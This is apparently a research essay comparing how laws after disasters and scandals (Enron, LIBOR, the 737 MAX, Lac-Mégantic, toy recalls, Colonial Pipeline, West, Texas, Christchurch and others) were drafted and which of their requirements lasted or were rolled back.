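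The review was fast partly because the government asked one official, Wheatley, a narrow question. He also had evidence from the regulators' investigation of Barclays and could consult the banks without letting them write the recommendations. A governing majority in Parliament could then enact those recommendations without the separate bargaining in the House and Senate that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act needed.

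Wheatley had recognised the plan's weakness. Banks had largely stopped making the kind of unsecured loans that LIBOR was meant to measure, so even an honest bank often had to guess. He thought that replacing the rate at once would disrupt too many contracts, so he left a longer-term change to the market. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of the new Financial Conduct Authority, disclosed that banks had made only about 15 relevant transactions in all of 2016 for one of the published rates. The authority announced that it would stop compelling banks to contribute after 2021. Most LIBOR rates ended that year, and the main dollar rates followed in June 2023. Manipulating a benchmark remains an offence.

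### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

Shortly before the first 737 MAX crash, Congress pressed the FAA to delegate more certification work to manufacturers, in a law that President Trump signed on 5 October 2018. The Lion Air crash happened 24 days later, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash the following March brought the number of deaths to 346.

In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It had also made the system much more powerful during development, and some FAA staff who needed to know were unaware of the change. Accident agencies, a panel of aviation regulators and a House committee investigated and found many other problems.

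The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020, more than 21 months after the second crash, as part of a large spending and pandemic relief package. Many of its provisions closely match the investigators' findings.

| What investigators found | What the 2020 act required |
|---|---|
| Some FAA staff didn't know how powerful MCAS had become | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command |
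| Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds | The FAA must check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before delegating the related safety findings |
| Boeing employees doing checks for the FAA felt pressure from the company | The FAA approves each of these employees, and the company may not interfere with their work |
| Pilots faced several alarms at once | New airliner types must have an alerting system that distinguishes urgent warnings from lesser ones and helps the crew decide what to do first |

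The act also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. Even this law made a previously voluntary practice binding, by requiring the FAA to mandate safety management systems for manufacturers.

Congress narrowed delegation but didn't end it. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, had told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. That estimate deserves some scepticism because the FAA was defending its own system, but the agency couldn't have hired that many engineers quickly. The act therefore left much of the checking with Boeing's staff and tried to make them more independent of Boeing.

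The rule on cockpit alerts applied to any airliner type that the FAA had not certified by 27 December 2022. Boeing still had two versions of the MAX awaiting approval, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 already in service used an older alerting system, and Boeing argued that giving the new versions a different one would make it harder for pilots to switch between MAX versions. Relatives of the crash victims and the union representing American Airlines pilots opposed exempting the new versions.

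Congress gave Boeing the exemption in a spending law that President Biden signed two days after the deadline. The rule no longer applied to aircraft whose makers had sought certification before the 2020 act. In exchange, the law required two safety improvements across the MAX family: a better way to measure the angle of the nose to the oncoming air, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have three years after the MAX 10's certification to fit these improvements to existing aircraft.

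Boeing's argument had some merit, since mixed cockpits carry risks and the two additions address the false alarms in the crashes more directly than a general alerting standard would. But the original deadline had let Congress take credit for a strict rule in 2020 while postponing the cost, which later fell on one identifiable company with thousands of jobs and many orders at stake.

### Who wrote the rules, and what they left out

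| | Who drafted the plan | Time from scandal or crash to law | An important omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Congressional committees, with advice from former SEC officials | Eight months from Enron's bankruptcy, five weeks from WorldCom's disclosure | Companies still choose and pay their auditors |
| LIBOR reforms | A senior regulator, at the government's request | Less than six months from the Barclays fines | A replacement for a rate with too few transactions behind it |
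| 737 MAX reforms | Congressional committees, drawing on crash investigations | More than 21 months from the second crash | Most of the problems in Boeing's factories |

None of the three industries wrote the new laws, but each kept much of its earlier arrangements. The PCAOB began with the accountants' standards, banks went on estimating LIBOR, and Boeing's employees still certify aircraft for the FAA. The state took over only the supervision because it lacked the staff to do the work itself or, in LIBOR's case, a ready substitute.

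The omissions reflect who wrote the law and which proposals they had. Levitt and Turner had spent years on the problem of auditors' consulting work and had a remedy for it, while few people in Congress were offering an alternative to companies paying their own auditors. Oversight of the firms that audited privately held brokers also remained weak. Coates calls the use of such firms a key factor in Ponzi schemes like Bernard Madoff's, which came to light in 2008. Congress brought these firms under the PCAOB's inspections in 2010.

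The drafters of the 2020 aviation act had more time, almost two years, and unusually detailed evidence. They dealt thoroughly with how Boeing and the FAA approve a design, but the act didn't prevent a manufacturing failure in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had failed to reinstall four bolts. The part of the act most relevant to that kind of mistake called for a rule on manufacturers' safety management systems, which the FAA didn't finish until three months after the blowout.

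## Which rules last and which are rolled back

Congress exempted Boeing from the 2020 act's rule on cockpit alerts just as the rule was about to cost the company money, but left most of the act alone. In many laws passed after accidents, some requirements last while others are rolled back. Comparing requirements that came from the same incident helps explain the difference, since the victims and the public anger were the same for all of them.

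New laws are more fragile than old ones. Eric Patashnik, a Brown University political scientist who wrote *Reforms at Risk* about what happens to American reforms after they pass, summarised the research in an interview with Matt Grossmann of the Niskanen Center. In each of its first ten years, a federal programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing or ending, including a 1 percent chance of ending. At those rates, 60 to 66 percent of programmes would last their first decade unchanged, and those that do are much less likely to change or end afterwards. *How long do policy changes matter* estimates the half-life of a policy at about 50 years. None of these figures is specific to safety regulation, which can be easier to undo when it is an agency rule.

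### Tank cars and brakes after Lac-Mégantic

On 6 July 2013, a parked train carrying crude oil rolled downhill into the small town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Its tank cars were DOT-111s, an old design that punctured easily. The American railroads' trade association had adopted a tougher standard for new cars in 2011, but US federal law still allowed the old design.

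In May 2015 the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates dangerous cargo in the United States, issued a rule in coordination with the Federal Railroad Administration that made a stronger tank car mandatory (PHMSA, 2015). The DOT-117 exceeds the industry's 2011 standard, with a thicker shell, full-height shields at both ends, better valves and fire protection. The rule also required electronically controlled brakes on trains with 70 or more cars of flammable liquid if they travelled faster than 30 miles an hour. Electronic brakes all receive the signal to brake at the same time. On an ordinary freight train, the signal is a change in air pressure that passes from car to car, so the rear starts braking later than the front.

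The car design is still in force, but PHMSA repealed the brake requirement in September 2018. PHMSA (2018) describes both requirements as the result of industry-led work. Two railroads, BNSF and Norfolk Southern, had asked to run trial trains with electronic brakes, and in 2008 regulators adopted the railroads' own standard for companies that chose to use the brakes. So industry involvement can't explain why only one requirement survived.

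In December 2015, Congress passed and President Obama signed a transport law that extended the phase-out of older tank cars to all flammable liquids. The law also ordered a new study of the brakes and gave the Department of Transportation two years to decide whether they were worth the money. By then oil prices had fallen and fewer oil trains were running. GAO found that the department's forecasts of rail traffic, derailments and injuries might be too high.

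The new analysis used three forecasts of oil traffic. With future costs and benefits discounted at 7 percent a year, the brakes would cost between $275 million and $492 million over 20 years and bring benefits of $94 million to $198 million. Much of the benefit had little to do with safety. In the "low" traffic forecast, avoided damage made up $48 million of the $131 million total, and the rest was savings on things like fuel, wheels and inspections. To break even, the brakes would have had to prevent about six times as much damage as the department expected. The department later admitted that it had left out up to $117 million in benefits, but costs exceeded benefits by more than that in all three forecasts.

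The review of the repealed train-braking rule began under Obama, and GAO had criticised the original analysis before Trump took office. The change of government may also have mattered. *Trump Rolls Back Train-Braking Rule Meant to Keep Oil Tankers from Exploding* (Fleishman, 2018) presented the repeal as Trump officials reversing an Obama-era rule.

Cost-benefit analysis doesn't fully explain the difference either. In 2015 PHMSA estimated that replacing or upgrading existing tank cars would cost about $1.7 billion and bring benefits of $0.4 billion to $1.7 billion. The brakes would cost $0.5 billion and bring benefits of $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, a better return than the tank cars. The decline in oil traffic would have reduced the benefits of stronger cars too, but Congress hadn't ordered a new estimate of those.

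Who would pay probably made a difference. Shippers and leasing companies own nearly all American tank cars, and the railroads had called for a stronger design after Lac-Mégantic. But the railroads fought the brake requirement, which would have affected their locomotives and crews. Locomotives and training accounted for $137 million of the $376 million cost in the low forecast.

The tank-car and brake requirements also had different deadlines. Under the 2015 law, the weakest cars had to stop carrying crude oil by January 2018, and the last deadline for other flammable liquids is in 2029. The brake requirement would not have applied to any train until January 2021. By the time PHMSA repealed it, car owners had already spent heavily on better cars, while railroads could still avoid nearly all the cost of the brakes.

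### Toys, lead and second-hand bicycles

In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys from American shops, many of them because of lead paint or small magnets that children could swallow. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which, among other things, made the toy industry's voluntary standard, ASTM F963, mandatory. The standard covers hazards such as sharp edges and small parts, and the main toymakers already designed their products to meet it.

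The act also addressed the problem of outdated editions, which offshore regulators have with oil industry standards. When ASTM revises the toy standard, it notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The new edition becomes law 180 days later unless the commission decides within 90 days that the revision doesn't improve safety. The 2023 edition became mandatory in April 2024. The disadvantage is that a private committee can change the law if the commission does nothing.

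The act's lead limits caused much more trouble. They applied to the lead content of almost everything made mainly for children aged 12 or younger, whether or not a child was likely to swallow any of the lead. The limit was due to fall in steps, reaching 100 parts per million on 14 August 2011. The CPSC voted 3 to 2 that it lacked the evidence to declare that manufacturers couldn't meet this limit. *Fixing the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act* (Duvall, Yeung and Zilioli, 2011) explained that, without a change in the law, it would have become illegal to sell or even resell existing products above that limit, although many had been legal when they were made.

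President Obama signed an amendment, *Public Law 112-28* (2011), two days before the deadline. It applied the new limit only to products made after the limit took effect. According to Ad Law Access' *Legislation Passed by Congress in One Day Provides Some Relief* (2011), Congress also exempted children's off-road vehicles and most used products, including old library books, and allowed up to 300 parts per million in the metal parts of bicycles.

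The 2011 amendment to the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 was more a repair than a rollback, because the 100 parts per million lead limit stayed in force for most new children's products. People who made and tested toys had argued over the toy standard for years, but the lead limits also affected charity shops, libraries and motorbike dealers, who had played no part in the scandal and could show legislators absurd results. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could do little for them, because the 2008 act let it exempt a product only if a child would not absorb any lead from it.

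### Pipeline security by temporary order

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees the security of American pipelines. Before 2021, its cybersecurity guidelines for pipeline companies were voluntary, and it didn't track how many companies followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline discovered that criminals had infected its computers with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. For about a week the company shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline supplying fuel to the East Coast, and many petrol stations in the Southeast ran out. TSA's emergency directive *Enhancing Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021) took effect on 28 May and was due to expire after a year. It required operators of critical pipelines to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents, and compare their practices with TSA's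 voluntary guidelines.

A second directive that July required specific technical protections, some of them taken from federal guidelines written for organisations in general. Pipeline companies objected strongly, and The Record reported that the backlash forced TSA to allow more flexibility. Some of their complaints were reasonable, because a company can update an office computer overnight but may have to stop part of a pipeline to update the equipment that controls it.

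The 2022 version set results for companies to achieve instead of prescribing methods (TSA, 2022). Each operator writes a plan for achieving them. *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by the cybersecurity company Dragos, lists what the plan must cover, including identifying critical systems, controlling access to them, monitoring for intruders, and dividing networks so that an attack on one part can't easily spread. This resembles the safety-case approach that Britain and Norway use offshore.

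TSA kept this approach when it renewed the directive in 2023 (TSA, 2023), and it renewed the directive again in 2024. The next version took effect in May 2025, under a new president. A board of senior officials must ratify directives like these for them to last more than 90 days, and DHS recorded the board's approval of both 2024 renewals.

In November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent regulation, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*. It would cover 115 pipeline operators and 178 rail, transit and bus operators, at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. The comment period ended in February 2025, but TSA had not issued a final rule by June 2026. The Congressional Research Service thought President Trump's orders to reduce regulation could delay the rule or narrow its scope. Five years after the Colonial Pipeline attack, pipeline companies' cybersecurity duties still came mainly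 from the temporary directives.

### The chemical accident rule since West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. That August President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve the safety of chemical plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to revise its Risk Management Program. The program, an accident-prevention rule written under the 1990 law passed after Bhopal, covers roughly 12,000 facilities.

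EPA published the revision on 13 January 2017, a week before President Trump's first inauguration. Plants would have to look for the root cause of a serious accident or near miss, and hire an outside auditor after an accident. Oil refineries, paper mills and chemical manufacturers would have to consider safer technologies, and all covered plants would have to coordinate more closely with local emergency services. But EPA did not add ammonium nitrate, the substance that had exploded, to the programme's list of chemicals.

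The White House Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda records the rest of the rule's history. EPA received three petitions to reconsider the 2017 revision, and in December 2019 it repealed several of the main provisions and kept others in modified form. President Biden ordered a review in January 2021, and in March 2024 EPA restored much of what it had repealed and added requirements. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order.

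EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed in February to cut the rule back again. Among other changes, the proposal would no longer require existing plants to study safer technologies (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). It was still a proposal in August, when the law firm Spencer Fane counted 14 substantive issues in it (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who has campaigned for a stronger rule for six years, called the process a "never-ending game of ping pong" (*EPA, "Common Sense" is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, 2026).

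EPA expects the proposed cuts to save companies $235 million to $242 million a year. It wants to remove burdens when no specific data show that they reduce accidents. A regulator should ask for evidence, but there has been almost no time to collect any on these requirements. EPA repealed the 2017 provisions on audits and safer technologies before companies had to comply with them, and most of the 2024 requirements don't apply until May 2027.

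### Whether companies had already paid

Patashnik argues that a reform is more likely to last if it gives people a stake in keeping it, divides its opponents, and leads companies to make investments that are hard to reverse. For example, an owner who has bought stronger tank cars doesn't want competitors to go back to cheap ones. According to Brown University's summary of *Reforms at Risk*, lasting reforms also destroy the old arrangements around a policy and change its politics.

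| Requirement | When companies first had to comply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger tank cars | 2018 for the weakest cars in crude oil service | Still in force |
| Electronic train brakes | Due in 2021 | PHMSA repealed it in 2018 |
| Toy standard | 2009 | Still in force, with regular updates |
| Lead limit of 100 parts per million | Due on 14 August 2011 | Congress narrowed it two days earlier |
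| Pipeline cybersecurity | 2021 | TSA rewrote it in 2022 and kept renewing it |
| Chemical plants: coordination with emergency services | 2018 | EPA kept it, with changes, in 2019 |
| Chemical plants: outside audits and safer technologies | Due in 2021 | EPA repealed both in 2019, restored them in 2024 and proposed new cuts in 2026 |

Opponents of a rule did best when they acted before its compliance deadline. For example, in 2010 Congress exempted small companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement that an auditor check internal controls, after the SEC had repeatedly postponed the requirement for them.

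The pattern could be misleading, because regulators tend to give companies more time to meet expensive requirements, and companies fight those requirements hardest. A long delay may therefore reflect strong opposition as well as give opponents more time to act. The tank car requirements were the most expensive part of the 2015 rail rule and still survived, which is some evidence that timing itself matters. But the railroads supported them, so the comparison is imperfect.

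Rules that impose mostly one-time costs are also probably more likely to last than rules with recurring costs. Most of the expense of a stronger tank car comes when the owner buys or upgrades it, so repeal would save that owner little. An outside audit costs money every time, so a company that has paid for five would still save money by avoiding the sixth. For example, the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required large banks to test whether they could survive a severe recession. Coffee (2018) thinks these stress tests may have been among the act's most useful provisions, but in 2018 Congress exempted many mid-sized banks that had been running them for years.

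### When public attention fades

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the law professor John Coffee (2012) offers a less hopeful theory than Patashnik's. Investors are numerous and poorly organised, while the financial industry is well funded and always present in Washington. In his account, a crisis gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise the investors and pass a law. Once the crisis is over, the industry regains its advantage. Officials carry out the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and eventually Congress erodes the statute. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

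Coffee also replies to critics such as Romano, who regard laws made after crises as badly designed. Coffee accepts that these laws often have flaws, but argues that the later part of the cycle usually removes them quickly, and that the greater danger is losing useful protections at the same time. The lead amendment fits the first half of that argument, since Congress removed the lead limit's worst results and kept the limit. The brake repeal is harder to classify. The department had a serious argument about costs, but the repeal would probably have faced more resistance in 2014, when the Lac-Mégantic disaster was still recent.

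Fading public attention explains less well why requirements from the same incident fared differently. Attention to Lac-Mégantic faded equally for tank cars and for brakes, but the industry was united against only one of the two requirements. Fading attention also cannot explain why EPA strengthened the chemical rule in 2024, eleven years after West. Advocates of regulation can also stay organised, and in 2024 they had a sympathetic administration.

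New accidents can renew attention to a rule without saving it. In February 2023, the month of the East Palestine derailment, Earthjustice and other environmental groups appealed against the repeal of the brake requirement, but the original rule wouldn't have covered that train, which carried mixed freight. LA School Report's *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk* (2026), a commentary opposing the new EPA proposal, describes four chemical incidents around Los Angeles over one weekend in May 2026. One of them, involving a tank at risk of exploding, forced 50,000 residents to evacuate. EPA had not withdrawn its proposal by August.

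### Changes of government and the form of the law

The chemical rule has changed direction with every change of party in the White House since 2017. The other cases don't follow elections so closely. A Republican president signed the toy law and a Democrat signed its amendment, and both passed Congress with overwhelming support. TSA issued its pipeline directives under Biden and renewed them under Trump. Patashnik cites research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that Congress is more likely to repeal laws that one party passed alone than laws with support from both parties, even when the total number of votes was the same.

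A rule published just before a hostile administration takes office can survive. The Coast Guard issued cybersecurity rules for ships and ports on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's second inauguration, and they took effect that July. They may have seemed less threatening than the 2017 chemical rule because they applied only to companies that already had to keep security plans. But those companies have until July 2027 to submit their cybersecurity plans, so it is too early to tell whether the rules will last.

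A change of government matters more when the new administration can change a rule without Congress. EPA could rewrite the chemical rule through an agency procedure, but only Congress could correct the lead limits. Statutes are hard to repeal even for a party that controls Congress, as Ragusa argues in Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies*. That difficulty helped the PCAOB survive in 2025, but it can also keep a mistake in force. Charity shops had to wait three years for Congress to fix the lead limits.

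A statute may also have little effect if it depends on an agency to write the rules. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the act to Colonial and to an earlier espionage campaign. Companies in 16 sectors, from dams to hospitals, would have to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. But the duty doesn't begin until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a regulation, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline. The regulation would cover about 316,000 organisations. Poireault's *US* (2026) reported in late September 2026, more than four years after the act passed, that companies were still waiting and that important details remained uncertain.

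TSA's directives had the weakest legal form of all these rules, but they became binding on pipeline companies three weeks after the attack. Their yearly expiry dates forced TSA to reconsider the text, which helped it replace the unpopular 2021 version within twelve months. But the expiry dates also let TSA end the requirements by not renewing them, without a vote in Congress, a cost-benefit analysis or a public comment period.

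## Which types of incident lead to lasting law

Deliberate attacks can lead to quick and durable rules, but they don't always. TSA imposed duties on pipeline companies three weeks after the Colonial attack. Australia took about as long to pass a criminal law after the mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, and that law is still in force. The shootings also led to a voluntary pledge and gave new urgency to an EU regulation that took another two years to adopt.

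### Three responses to Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The large platforms were already voluntarily sharing a database of hashes of terrorist content through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Hashes are digital fingerprints that let one platform recognise a video another has removed. The system worked poorly against the live broadcast, which had no fingerprint yet, and against the many edited copies that followed.

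The Australian government introduced its bill on 3 April, and the law took effect on 6 April, 22 days after the attack, according to Macpherson Kelley's *Australia introduces criminal sanctions for internet, content and hosting providers* (2019). A company that fails to remove "abhorrent violent material" quickly faces a fine of up to A$11.1 million or 10 percent of its annual turnover, whichever is greater, and an individual faces up to three years in prison (Attorney-General's Department, *Abhorrent violent material*). The definition covers only recordings that perpetrators or their accomplices make of terrorist violence, murder, attempted murder, rape, torture or violent kidnapping, so it excludes the Christchurch attacker's written manifesto.

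Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can notify a company that such material is on its service. The notice creates a presumption that the company knows about the material, which makes a prosecution easier, but it doesn't order the company to remove anything. eSafety's *Submission Parliamentary Joint Committee on Law Enforcement Inquiry* (2021) reports 24 notices about 15 items in the first two and a half years. Companies removed 13 of the items, and some said that the risk of prosecution was their only reason.

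eSafety thought the small number of notices was further evidence that the law deterred companies. That is a generous reading. Over the same period eSafety investigated 2,120 items that met the definition, nearly all of them showing child sexual abuse or torture. For child abuse material it usually alerted an international network of hotlines instead, because the network was fast and already existed.

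Two United Nations human rights experts had meant to comment on the bill, but Parliament passed it before they could, according to *Comments on New Australian Law on Online "Abhorrent Violent Material"* (2019). Douek (2019) argues in *Australia's 'Abhorrent Violent Material' Law* that the act treats a hard problem as one companies could solve if they tried, and that it encourages them to delete lawful material to be safe. A parliamentary committee reviewed the act in 2021 and recommended a regular forum with the industry. The Australian Government (2026) replied in May 2026 that, "given the passage of time", a substantive response was no longer appropriate. The act seems to have lasted partly because the government paid it little attention.

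A newer law, the Online Safety Act, has also replaced it for some purposes. Since January 2022 the act has let eSafety order companies to remove such material wherever they host it. By the end of 2025 eSafety had issued 74 removal notices under the part of the act on illegal or restricted content (eSafety, 2026). It also used the act against X over footage of a stabbing in a Sydney church in April 2024, but the two sides settled without testing how far the law reached.

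A less famous part of the Australian response did convert a voluntary measure into a binding rule in the strict sense. Soon after the shootings, internet providers voluntarily blocked websites that carried the video. In September 2019 eSafety formally directed them to block such sites for six months. The Online Safety Act then gave eSafety a permanent power to order blocking in a crisis, with civil penalties for providers that refuse.

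The second response was the Christchurch Call, which Jacinda Ardern and Emmanuel Macron launched in Paris two months after the attack. The companies promised to work to prevent uploads of terrorist content, reduce the risks of livestreaming, review their algorithms and regularly publish figures on what they removed. The text includes no targets, deadlines, inspections or penalties. By 2024, 56 governments and 19 companies supported the Call, according to the *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*. New Zealand stopped funding it that June, and a foundation took over.

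The foundation was still active in October 2026. In *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, its chief executive, Ash (2026), considers the protocol for responding to attacks one of the Call's clearest achievements, but worries that similar forums are losing participants and money. The industry's own body was also still active, with 44 member companies in November, according to GIFCT (2026).

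Voluntary schemes in this field have been weak on public reporting. InnovationAus reported that by early 2024 Google, Meta, WhatsApp, X, Telegram and Reddit had not supplied information on terrorist content under a separate voluntary framework run by the OECD. That March, eSafety sent all six a legal demand for the information. It says their answers exposed gaps in how they detected and removed terrorist content.

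The third response, the EU's Terrorist Content Online Regulation, lets a national authority order a company to remove terrorist content within one hour and requires services with a terrorist content problem to take preventive measures. The European Commission proposed it in September 2018, six months before the Christchurch attack, so the attack can't have prompted the proposal. Albus's *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed* explains that the proposal followed three years of voluntary cooperation with the platforms and a non-binding recommendation. Christchurch may still have helped to get the regulation passed. Margaritis Schinas, a vice-president of the Commission, presented it as a way to stop attacks like Christchurch from polluting "screens and minds", according to EUbusiness. The EU adopted it in April 2021, and it applied from June 2022.

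Some member states use the EU regulation much more than others. Six had issued a total of at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). German police issued 482 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, while Irish police issued one in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*. Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) attributes the German decline to companies complying with the informal requests that police usually send first. Complying is voluntary, but a company that ignores a request can expect an order and then a fine. Albus worries that the one-hour deadline and high fines lead companies to remove too much, especially where no judge reviews the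 order.

All three responses have lasted more than five years, including the one that no government can enforce, so their survival is weak evidence of their value.

### The Dangerous Dogs Act

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is a well-known example of a hasty law that lasted. In May 1991, after a run of dog attacks, a pit bull badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford. Within days, the home secretary promised action, and the act took effect on 12 August. It banned pit bull terriers and three rarer types of dog, and required courts to order the destruction of illegally kept dogs.

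The main criticism is that the ban depends on what a dog looks like, so it covers dogs that have never bitten anyone and leaves out dangerous dogs of other types. In 2008 the Court of Appeal called the act "a notoriously ill-conceived statute" (*Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991*, 2025). Parliament gave courts more discretion in 1997, and in 2014 it extended owners' liability for dangerous dogs to attacks on private property. But it kept the ban, and in 2023, after several deaths, the government added the XL Bully to the list of banned types.

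Faunalytics' *'Dangerous' Dogs*, a summary of research on the law, lists reasons for keeping the ban, including the strength of some types of dog, public opinion and the lack of a practical substitute. Blame probably matters too, because a minister who repealed the ban would be blamed if a pit bull then killed a child, whereas few people blame a minister for keeping a pointless ban. The ban also burdens scattered dog owners rather than an organised industry like the railroads, which had a lot of money at stake and defeated the brake rule.

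Lodge and Hood (2002), in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies*, compared dog laws in several Western European countries. They found that under some political conditions even a single bite can force a government to respond. But similar attacks led to different laws, depending on each country's institutions and which governments had the power to act. In Germany, for instance, the states are mainly responsible for dog control, so a fatal attack in Hamburg in 2000 led to many different state rules as well as federal restrictions on importing dogs.

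### Comparing the incidents

Most incidents can be sorted by a few features that don't depend on what happened afterwards. These include whether the harm fell on identifiable people or was spread thinly, whether the incident was accidental or deliberate, whether it was the first of its kind or followed similar ones, and whether the harm occurred or was narrowly avoided. Where companies had made a safety promise, incidents also differ in whether the companies broke it or kept it and found it too weak.

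The table compares 16 incidents on these features. It gives the number of months from each incident to the adoption of a statute, regulation or order, although companies often had longer to comply.

| Incident | Type | Existing standard | Months to a binding rule | Source of the text | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1970s | Feared accident, no harm | Research funding guidelines | No federal law | – | Guidelines, in looser form |
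| Bhopal, 1984 | Accident, thousands of deaths | No common industry programme | 22 | Congress | Emergency planning and public register |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Accident, diffuse harm | Spill plan that failed | 17 | Congress, with earlier drafts | Main duties |
| British dog attacks, 1991 | Repeated, identifiable victims | None for banned types | 2 | Government | Ban, since extended |
| Enron and WorldCom, 2001–02 | Repeated fraud, diffuse harm | Peer review, kept but too weak | 8 | Congress, with earlier proposals | Regulator and most duties |
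| Blackout, 2003 | Accident, diffuse harm | Industry standards, broken | 24 (46 to enforcement) | Industry | Standards and fines |
| Toy recalls, 2007 | Repeated defects, risk to children | Industry toy standard | About 12 | Industry, and Congress on lead | Toy standard, narrower lead limit |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Accident, 11 deaths | Industry standard that many ignored | 6 | Industry and regulator | Main duties |
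| LIBOR, 2012 | Repeated manipulation, diffuse harm | Trade association's rules, too weak | 6 | Senior regulator | Criminal offence, but not the rate |
| West, Texas, 2013 | Explosion, 15 deaths | Federal rule that omitted the chemical | 45 | Regulator | Some duties, others in dispute |
| Lac-Mégantic, 2013 | Accident, 47 deaths | Industry standard for new cars | 22 | Regulator, building on industry work | Tank cars, but not brakes |
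| Equifax, 2017 | Deliberate attack, diffuse harm | Patchwork of state and federal rules | No general federal law | – | Narrower state and agency rules |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Repeated accident, 346 deaths | Binding rules with delegated checks | 21 from second crash | Congress, from investigations | Most duties, with an exemption for the MAX |
| Christchurch, 2019 | Deliberate attack, 51 deaths | Platforms' shared database, too weak | Australia under 1, EU 25 | Australian government; European Commission before the attack | Both laws |
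| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Deliberate attack, diffuse harm | Voluntary federal guidelines | Under 1 | Regulator | Temporary directives, renewed yearly |
| East Palestine, 2023 | Accident, no immediate deaths | Railroad's policy, kept but too weak | None after 44 | – | Industry's pledge on detectors |

The clearest difference between deliberate acts and other incidents is how quickly binding rules followed. Leaving aside the EU regulation, which predates its incident, four rules followed deliberate acts, and none took longer than eight months. Nine followed accidents, defects or dog attacks, and half of those took 21 months or more. If intent made no difference to speed, the four deliberate cases would rank this close to the fastest less than 2 percent of the time. One possible reason is that a fraud or an attack has a culprit, while investigators may need a year or more to establish the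 cause of an accident. Deliberate acts don't always lead to a law, though. Congress passed no general data security law after criminals attacked Equifax.

Nearly all the binding rules lasted, which leaves too little variation to explain much about which incidents lead to lasting law. The 13 incidents that led to binding rules produced 14 of them, counting Australia and the EU separately, and 13 of the 14 still have their main duties after at least five years. That count is generous, because the pipeline rules depend on yearly renewal and the LIBOR rate no longer exists. The exception is EPA's chemical rule after West, whose provisions on audits and safer technologies didn't survive their first three years. West had identifiable victims, most of them emergency responders, which should have helped the rule last. But the rule took longer to issue than any other in the table, and EPA published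 it a week before a hostile administration took office.

The presence of identifiable victims doesn't clearly distinguish the incidents that led to law from those that didn't. None of the three incidents without a general federal law had killed anyone when Congress considered it, but the Enron fraud, the LIBOR scandal and the Colonial attack caused mainly financial or economic harm and still led to binding rules. Repetition seems to distinguish the cases better, because every repeated incident in the table led to a rule. But hindsight may affect which incidents count as repeated, since it is easy to find an earlier example once a law has passed. Equifax, for example, counts as a single incident here, though large data breaches had been in the news for years.

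The distinction between broken and weak commitments is more useful for predicting what a law will contain. As the blackout and Enron cases showed, lawmakers can make an existing standard mandatory if companies ignored it, but they need to write a different one if companies complied and the harm happened anyway. The tank-car rule resembles the Enron case. LIBOR is harder to classify because traders were dishonest and the rules were also too weak to stop them.

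### Whether a ready text and a regulator matter more

The type of incident may matter less than whether the government already has a workable text and a regulator with the power to impose it. The offshore regulator had both after Deepwater Horizon and issued its rule in six months. After the explosion in West, Texas, EPA had the power but no finished revision of its rule, and took almost four years to issue one.

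A ready text helps less when no regulator has the authority to impose it. In 2003 federal regulators lacked the authority to impose the electricity industry's standards, and the law took two years to pass. After the East Palestine derailment, senators had a bipartisan bill within weeks, but 44 months later there was still no law. Having both a text and a regulator with authority doesn't guarantee speed. The tank-car regulator had legal authority and an industry design to build on, and still needed 22 months to issue its rule.

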